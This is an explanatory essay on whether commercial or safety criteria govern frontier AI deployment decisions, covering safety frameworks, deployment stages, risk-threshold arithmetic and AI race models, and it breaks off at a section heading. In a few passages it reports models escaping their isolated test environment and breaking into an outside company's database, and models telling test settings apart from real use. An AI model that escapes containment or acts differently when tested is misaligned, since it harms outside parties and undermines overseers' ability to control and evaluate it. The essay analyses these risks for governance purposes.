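# Whether commercial or safety criteria govern AI deployment decisions

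## AI deployment decisions and who makes them

A deployment decision is a choice to start or expand the use of an AI system, inside or outside the company that developed it. The highest-stakes decisions concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the number of general-purpose AI users at almost a billion.

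The release of an AI model is only the most visible of many deployment decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, describes it as the last of potentially hundreds, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A company can also decide differently at different stages. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, late in 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model, postponed the general release of some existing advanced models, and separately limited its own staff's use of a model during testing.

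### The documents behind a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Most of its rules are conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer must have certain protections working before anyone outside the company can use it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists other features the policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of internal and external oversight.

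OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold poses a new kind of danger, and safeguards must be in place while it is still in development.

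Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership, and the group makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision.

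OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process that still includes the advisory group and the board's safety committee. The process also includes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to outsiders.

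A system card is a developer's published report on one model. It describes how the developer trained the model, what the tests found, what risks the model poses and where it falls short. The card usually comes out with the model, so the public reads it after the developer has decided to deploy it.

Both kinds of document depend on tests that are less reliable than they appear. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, and that performance before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

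Deployment decisions also draw on commercial documents, such as revenue forecasts, price lists, estimates of how many users the data centres can serve, and guesses about when a rival will launch. Companies seldom publish these. OpenAI's framework lists the safety reports that reach the chief executive but no revenue forecast, though the chief executive presumably sees one before setting a launch date. Outsiders who want to know why a company released a model can therefore usually read the safety documents but not the commercial ones.

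### From the first training run to the hospital ward

Take an imaginary frontier model. Work on it starts in earnest with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Senior management decides when to begin. There is no model to test yet, so the safety papers are forecasts: results from the previous model and from small trial runs, an estimate of what the new one will be able to do, and an assessment of how well the company could protect its weights from theft. (The weights are the learned numerical values that make up the model. Whoever has them can run it.)

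Developers lose valuable time when they delay the start of a training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American developers, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Management can also stop a run halfway and delete or lock up the unfinished weights, but the company does not recover the money. Companies commit much of that money years ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

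Internal deployment begins when a developer's own staff start using a working model, for example to write code or do research. This can happen long before a public release or without one. The same management makes the decision, based on early test results. The company may not have published a card for the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Meanwhile, the model gains considerable access to other systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November post, reports that the company's employees can give the model access to the wider internet, their workplace chat, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

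A company can quickly switch off a model it is using internally. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can cut off further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, and that it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past its network isolation in September. It is harder to reverse what a model has already done, especially if staff have used it to help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in this way, so that researchers can examine it.

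The developer next gives access to selected customers, perhaps a few large companies or a group of vetted security researchers. Product executives now have a strong influence on the decision, and contracts and prices are considered alongside test results. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers' programs send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The developer can check who the customers are, monitor their requests, limit the volume and close accounts. Of all the steps outside the company, this is the easiest to reverse. A few customers will complain, and closing an account does not retrieve anything dangerous that a customer has already extracted.

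General release makes the model available to any customer or member of the public. The decision file is largest at this stage, containing the capability and safeguard reports, a draft system card, the launch plan and the forecast. In some places the law imposes additional duties. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides. Management briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, an arrangement OpenAI announced when it made the committee independent.

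A developer that still hosts the model can fix a fault for every user at once, disable a feature or withdraw the model. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive over time as other firms build products on the model. Others can also copy some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

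Some developers go further and publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a third party, study it, and adapt it to a language or trade that the developer ignored. They can also remove its safeguards by training it further. Before publishing the weights, a careful developer therefore also needs to test what the model can do after someone has tried to make it more dangerous. OpenAI ran such a test on the open-weight models it released in August 2025 and reported that the altered versions stayed below its High threshold.

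Nobody can undo the public release of a model's weights. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere and the developer cannot force a repair on any of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions like this exists only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand.

The organisation that uses the model, rather than its developer, makes the last decision. A hospital's managers and senior doctors decide whether the model reads patient notes, a bank's risk officers decide whether it screens loan applications, and a minister or procurement office decides whether it sorts benefit claims. They have the system card, the supplier's sales material, a contract, a budget and, if they are careful, results from their own trial, but they do not normally see the developer's internal reports. The gap between test and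 practice is widest at this stage. For example, AI systems have diagnosed more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings, yet Bengio and colleagues judge that they lack the reliability and consistency that clinical use requires.

An adopter can cancel its contract for an AI system, but by then it may have retrained staff and redesigned its procedures around the system, and a patient may have gone home with the wrong diagnosis. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect any harm to affect adopters first, so they would ask a hospital the same questions as a laboratory, beginning with who has the power to stop the system.

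### Commercial and safety criteria

Under a commercial criterion, a firm deploys an AI system when it expects deployment to improve its revenue, market position or funding. Under a safety criterion, a firm deploys a system only when the expected harm, or the chance of a severe harm, is below a stated limit. A ferry company applies a safety criterion when it keeps its boats in port above a certain wind speed, however many passengers are waiting.

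Commercial and safety criteria often lead to the same decision. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice loses customers and attracts lawsuits, so even a developer that cares only about money has reason to fix it.

Commercial and safety criteria are more likely to lead to different decisions when there is external harm, which is harm to people other than the firm and its customers that the firm does not pay for. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning makes money for its owner and entertains its customers, but it keeps the neighbours awake, and the owner does not have to compensate them.

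AI models can cause harm outside the company developing them before they have any customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

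### What "safety" covers

Safety includes preventing harm to a single user, such as false advice about a drug or deeper isolation for someone who talks to a model every night. It also includes preventing harm to other identifiable people, such as fraud and fake intimate images, and harm across a society, such as mass manipulation or the loss of many jobs at once. The most severe harms are catastrophes: a biological weapon made with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

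Safety frameworks mostly cover the most severe harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and handles smaller harms through other policies. This narrow scope makes sense because a document that tries to rank every risk may give the worst ones too little attention. But it also lets a company be strict about one kind of harm and lax about another, and truthfully say that a model passed its safety framework when the framework doesn't cover the harm in question.

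The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, left out persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would address the problem by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI again treated harmful manipulation as a safety matter, but only in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

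A firm might filter insults and sexual content very carefully because they embarrass paying customers, but spend too little on protecting its model weights from theft because customers wouldn't notice the weak security until a theft happened.

### The question

When a firm's commercial and safety criteria conflict, which one determines whether an AI system is deployed? Where the commercial criterion prevails, can regulation, liability, professional norms or company charters change the outcome without giving control of the technology to a power that the people subject to it cannot challenge in court, vote out or openly criticise?

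Whether commercial or safety criteria govern deployment matters most for catastrophic risks, because the usual corrections work badly there. After an ordinary product failure, sales drop, customers sue, and the firm repairs the product or goes out of business. An epidemic engineered with an AI model's help would mostly kill people who had never dealt with the developer, and the damages would exceed anything the developer could pay. If the model's weights were public, the model would also remain in circulation afterwards. Much therefore depends on the developer's advance judgement of the risk, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone to validate that judgement before release.

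## What it means for a criterion to govern a decision

A criterion governs a deployment decision if changing the facts it depends on would have changed the decision. For example, safety criteria governed a company's release of a model if, with the same commercial stakes, the company would have held the model back had tests shown that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Commercial criteria governed the release if, with the same safety results, the company would have waited had no rival been about to launch and had waiting cost nothing.

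The commercial criterion governed a deployment decision if different commercial stakes would have changed the decision but different safety results would not. The safety criterion governed if the reverse was true. If a change in either could have altered the decision, the company was trading safety against money, and the size of the change needed shows the rate at which it traded them.

American courts apply a similar test to employers with mixed motives. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a teacher claimed that a school board had dropped him for constitutionally protected speech. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the board would not be liable if it proved that it would have made the same decision anyway. The Court later applied the rule to racial discrimination in *Texas v. Lesage*. In both cases, it accepted that an institution can consider a factor that does not determine its decision.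 A company's executives can likewise read a safety report, worry about it, and release the model on the date they had already chosen.

### Limit, weight and justification

Safety can serve in a decision as a limit that applies no matter how much revenue is at stake, a factor that the company weighs against revenue, or a justification that the company gives afterwards.

Aviation has a clear example of a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer cannot exceed this limit even if the aircraft would sell well.

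AI developers usually base their limits on what a model can do rather than on the risk this creates, because nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and no one knows how many people would try to misuse a given model. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and for now treat risk limits as one consideration among several. But a company that relies on capability limits can lose sight of the harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that these limits mostly capture whether harm is possible, and often neglect circumstances that affect how likely it is.

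When a company weighs safety against other considerations, a large enough gain can outweigh it. If the company counts only its own lawsuits, fines and lost customers, it is still applying the commercial criterion, because it treats harm as a business expense. If it also counts losses to everyone else, it is doing something closer to a public cost-benefit analysis. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to quantify, though they note that some developers' frameworks refer to it.

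Many industries set a limit on risk and weigh safety against cost below it. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

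Safety is only a justification when the company decides on other grounds and then explains the decision in terms of safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which someone acts. A system card can give true and excellent reasons for a release that didn't influence the people who approved it. Showing that a model was safe enough to release therefore doesn't show that safety governed the release.

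### A worked example

Suppose a company would make $200 million more by releasing a model now than in three months. The delay would let its engineers fix a fault that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $500 million.

The company expects to bear only 10% of any harm, partly because it would go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone. Its own expected loss is therefore $50 million, and it releases the model. In general, a company that reasons this way releases when

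gain from releasing now > share of harm it bears × probability of harm × size of harm.

The break-even share is $200 million divided by $500 million, or 40%. If a court or an insurer made the company bear more than that, it would wait.

If the gain rises to $600 million, even a company that bears all the harm releases the model, because the gain is more than $500 million. A company that accepts at most a 0.1% chance of such harm waits in both cases, because the 1% chance is ten times its limit.

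The same arithmetic gives the probability of harm above which each company would wait:

| How the company treats harm | Gain of $200m | Gain of $600m |
|---|---|---|
| Bears 10% of it | 4% | 12% |
| Bears all of it | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Fixed limit | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Bad enough test results would stop all three companies from releasing a model. An executive who says, perhaps sincerely, that the company would never release a model it thought too dangerous therefore reveals little. It is more useful to know whether the company's threshold for "too dangerous" changes when more money is at stake.

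A fixed limit can make a company wait, giving up a $600 million gain to prevent $500 million of expected harm. That is a bad trade if the gain reflects real benefits to the public and the estimates are right. But such estimates are seldom reliable. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the expected harm could be from $50 million to $2.5 billion, and the calculation could support either decision.

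A limit can also be too lenient when used alone. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.08%, so the expected harm is $40 million, and the gain from releasing now is only $10 million. The company with the 0.1% limit is allowed to release, while a company that bore all the harm would wait. The ALARP standard addresses this by requiring companies to keep weighing costs even when the risk is below the limit.

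### Hard cases

The test cannot separate safety from profit when both favour the same decision. Either reason alone would lead the company to delay the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, so nobody can tell from the delay which criterion governs. The same is true of most ordinary releases, where a model passes its safety tests and is expected to sell well.

Only decisions in which commercial and safety criteria conflict can show which one governs, and even these may not show much. A company that gives up $5 million to prevent harm might not give up $500 million.

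A company may also delay a release only to protect its reputation. For example, it might hold back an image generator because it produces degrading pictures of real people and journalists would notice. The test is whether the company would have released the generator if the harm were the same but journalists would not notice. If so, the commercial criterion governed, even though the delay spared people harm.

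In another case, a company announces three more months of safety testing, but its engineers need those months anyway to finish the product. The launch date would be the same without the safety concern, so the company is using safety as a justification, even if the testing is thorough and finds real faults.

A company that rewrites its limit after seeing the results is harder to judge. If a model exceeds the limit and the company raises the limit so that it can release the model, the old limit did not govern the decision. But the company may have raised it because the results showed that the test was badly designed. The two cases differ in whether the company would have made the same revision if the model had passed.

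In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. About 75% of these changes weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document, although the developers also added 173 new commitments. Where developers published an account of their revisions, readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from it, or 30% if a vague mention of the type of commitment counts as identifying a change. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, and announced that the revision had "sharpened" its capability levels.

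Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The study also doesn't compare the dates of the revisions with the dates of test results. It is good evidence that developers change their written limits, but it doesn't establish that they did so to let a particular model through.

The hardest case is a company whose executives sincerely believe that if they wait, a less careful competitor will take their customers and cause more harm than they would. This is an argument about safety, and it could be correct. Whether it governed their decision depends on what they would have done if the rival's plans were the same but their own company had no profit to gain. Their belief about safety governed if they would still have released the model, for example by giving it away at a loss, but not if they would have lost interest.

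Outsiders can seldom check such a belief, and it nearly always favours the more profitable decision. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected systems when judging their own risk, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem with "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, when the baseline is a competitor's latest model. If each release is a tenth riskier than the one before, the risk more than doubles in eight releases, even though each increase is small.

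### Evidence that would tell the roles apart

Nobody can rerun a decision with different facts, so outsiders have to infer what governed it. This is easier if the company set its limit on acceptable risk in advance, because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know what it is. Stock exchanges likewise set in advance the price fall at which trading will stop, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. The company's limit also has to be precise, because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves room for argument at launch.

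A fixed limit gives staff a reason to tamper with the risk estimate rather than the limit. If the limit is 0.1% and a launch depends on it, someone will be tempted to produce an estimate of 0.09%. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and dividing up the estimate. One group might judge how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen and another how much it helps an attacker release it, and neither would know what answer the company needed.

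The evidence that a safety criterion governed a decision is also stronger if the decision had a measurable cost, such as lost revenue, customers who went to a rival, or expensive chips left idle. A limit that has never cost the company anything might be a real limit that no model has reached, or one that the company would abandon at the first serious expense. Since companies rarely publish their forecasts, outsiders should be cautious about losses that only the company has measured.

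Outside verifiers can establish whether the limit existed before the results, whether the tests were sound, and when someone objected. The timing matters because a company can record a real objection after the decision, when it is too late to change it. Rosenbacke and his co-authors also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more revealing than the number of systems stopped. They add that outside evaluators can currently look and warn but cannot stop a deployment.

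Finally, if a criterion governs a company's decisions, the company should apply it consistently across cases. A single well-publicised delay is weak evidence. Applying the same limit to its most profitable model as to a minor one, and to internal deployment as well as general release, would be stronger evidence. Ziosi and colleagues find that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than on external release. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. It would be useful to know whether the neglected commitments were also the expensive ones.

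### Who should set the limit

A limit can govern a company's decisions and still be wrong. The company in the example could consistently follow a limit of 4%, the point where its own expected loss equals its $200 million gain. If it had to bear all the harm, that point would be 0.4%.

*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) argues that risk limits set by an industry would not in general serve society as a whole. The argument uses expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker chooses the option with the best average outcome by its own values. The paper is about Norway, where petroleum regulations require operators to set their own criteria for major accidents, on the principle that whoever runs a hazardous site is fully responsible for controlling it. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic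 accident is acceptable.

A democratic objection would also apply even if developers had no financial stake. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision and use talk of an arms race with China to justify looser standards. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the objection applies to any system that endangers people who had no say in it. It also applies to excessive caution, since a company that withholds a useful medical tool is deciding for the public too.

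The best reply is that someone has to decide in the meantime. Companies already accept some risk on the public's behalf each time they release a model, whether or not they write it down. They also know more than regulators about what their models can do and how customers use them, although governments know more about potential attackers. Public authorities also disagree with one another about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

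Koessler and her co-authors still regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set limits, because regulators have better incentives than companies. But they want companies to set explicit limits until regulators act. A company that does this could at least ask other people how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it defined its risk tolerance, because it found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or a regulator about this.

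## The argument that competition makes commercial criteria prevail

According to the competition argument, commercial criteria govern AI deployment even if everyone who makes the decisions would rather put safety first. The argument has four premises:

- Much of the harm that a model can do is external, so its developer does not pay for it.
- Delay costs a developer revenue and part of its lead.
- Investors, staff and customers leave developers that wait for developers that do not.
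- Developers cannot check how careful their rivals are, so none can count on the others to wait too.

If these premises are true, competition changes what each developer chooses, because developers lose more by waiting. In the worked example above, a company released a faulty model when its gain from releasing now was larger than the harm it expected to pay for. Competition increases that gain, and the company expects to pay for less of the harm when some of it falls on others. Competition also changes which developers' decisions matter. If a company keeps to a strict limit whatever its rivals do, they will overtake it, and after a few years its decisions will matter much less than theirs.

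Bengio and colleagues support the first two premises. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses a model to make a fake intimate image, for example, the person in the picture suffers most of the harm. Legal liability is uncertain, partly because the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, and the user share responsibility. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may also lose market share to a less careful one.

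Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, arguing that a developer that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A developer that waits may only leave the same people exposed to a rival's model. They also claim that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. This is plausible given how much money is already committed, but they offer no evidence of how investors have responded to actual delays.

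### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking more risk. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

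A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). In a commercial race, e would measure how much better it is to come first than second. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by taking more risks.

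If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams are in identical positions and choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so replacing one with the other gains it se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
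- If the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The gain and the loss must then be equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot be greater than 1, so the full result, which is the one in the paper, is s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

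With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1 and never cause a disaster. Three teams choose s = 0.67, and four choose s = 0.5, at which the winner causes a disaster half the time.

All four teams would prefer a safe race. If they all chose s = 1, each would have an expected score of 0.625, from a one-in-four chance of winning (worth 1) and a three-in-four chance of losing (worth 0.5). In equilibrium, each team's expected score is only half that, about 0.31. But the safe race is unstable, because a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 while the others stay at 1 raises its expected score from 0.625 to 0.64, and the other three have the same incentive. One team can't restore safety on its own either. If it went back to s = 1 while the others stayed at 0.5, it would win less than 2% of the time, and its expected score would fall to 0.26.

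This illustrates the competition argument. With four teams instead of two, the teams choose half as much safety, even though they value it just as much and the technology is no more dangerous.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams with more information. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses safety in proportion to that capability. Weak teams take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, and it takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second-best team. Its safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

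The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1 and e = 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 68% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% |

Ignorance is always safest in the model, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. Of the other two cases, openness is safer here, but secrecy tends to be safer when enmity is at its maximum.

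The result for public information suggests that a developer with a long lead can be careful without being overtaken, and that the danger is greatest when the leaders are close together, as Amodei says the leading American developers often are.

### Which assumptions matter

Every team in the model suffers fully from a disaster, whoever causes it. A race can therefore start without external harm, although such harm would presumably make it worse. The race does require a prize, because if e is 0, meaning that teams do not mind losing to a safe rival, they all choose complete safety.

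The model also assumes one race with one winner, and that a given cut in safety always increases speed by the same amount. The teams choose once and cannot make agreements or punish a rival who breaks them. No customer, court or regulator responds to what they do.

Commercial AI differs from the model on most of these points. Several developers sell similar AI systems at the same time, and they release new ones often enough to react to each other. A system that frequently fails loses customers, so some safety work helps a developer win. These differences make full safety easier to sustain, but not all of them reduce the danger. When several companies deploy AI systems, any of them can cause the disaster, whereas in the model only the winner can.

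Even if its assumptions hold, the model does not imply that competition always reduces safety. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 compete without giving up any safety. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether real developers are closer to that case or to the four-team case.

### Rivalry and unpaid harm

Developers move faster both because they want to win and because others bear part of the harm they risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two effects with a model in which three labs divide their computing power between research, safety work and serving customers. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs. Each lab counts only its own share of that loss.

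In Gan's model, racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule, set to maximise the labs' combined payoff, would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If Gan removes the commercial contest before making each lab count the whole loss from a catastrophe, the first step produces over 90% of that reduction. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest accounts for 65%. Devoting more computing power to safety is a poor substitute for slowing down. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% still leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe.

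These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show that real labs are racing because of the contest. It shows that if they are moving that fast, impatience and harm the labs don't bear explain less than a tenth of the pressure on them. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Customers have no effect on a lab's final payoff, so the model excludes any reward for reliability.

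Gan partly disagrees with the claim that a pause by one developer would leave the world no safer. When one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. This brings some benefit, though much less than if every lab had to follow the same rule.

Gan also helps to explain why information could be dangerous in one model and useful in practice. Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has kept a promise. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot make promises, so they can use what they learn only to race. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that Gan summarises, two firms can agree to a slower pace, and hidden capabilities make the agreement harder to sustain. Gan calculates that if every lab published its research at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read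 them too.

### People in a laboratory race

Models can only show what would happen if people responded to incentives in a certain way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually respond. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, each of whom played one company in a two-company race.

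In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units of play money, or 50 in a tie. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

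A nine-round game with the 90% maximum shows the temptation most clearly. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 units each.

Participants often chose Unsafe, even in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that their attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this group took more risks or fewer.

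The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This finding was exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for it after seeing the data. In the type of regression they had planned, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

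The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking competition caused. Only the players could be hurt, whereas much of the harm in the competition argument falls on outsiders. The most useful finding, that people tend to match each other, could support either side of the argument. Companies may copy a rival's caution as well as its carelessness, since participants were also more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had played Safe.

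### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran in late 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts who rated it gave an average 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Their average estimate fell to 7% when they assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures. This was one of the largest falls in the study, which suggests the experts do not think competition makes unsafe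 deployment inevitable.

The experts' percentages deserve less weight than their ranking of the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that the participants are specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The survey questions were also about harm, and a race could cause harm without determining most deployment decisions.

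Bengio and colleagues add little independent evidence on this point. They mainly summarize existing research on market failures, and they write that companies "may" face a choice between speed and safety. They also report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, and that evidence about the long-term effects is limited so far.

### Customers who pay for reliability

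Some harm that seems external to a developer falls directly on its customers. A bank whose AI model wrongly refuses a loan must answer to the applicant and the regulator, and it usually cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the model, so it has reason to pay more for a reliable one.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market of this kind. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If it gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, and they bargain over the fee for using the model.

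Competition between the agencies increases safety in this model. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. Each agency has this incentive, and together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

However, the developer may spend too little on safety training, even though its customers want safety, can recognise it and are willing to pay for it. The training benefits every agency, but the developer receives only part of that benefit in fees.

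Tsoy deals with frequent, fairly small errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The agencies pay for safety because accidents cost them money, and that motive gives them no reason to pay to protect strangers. A travel agency, for example, will not pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. The objection therefore defeats the premise about external harm for much of ordinary commerce, but not for catastrophic risks.

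### What large developers have to lose

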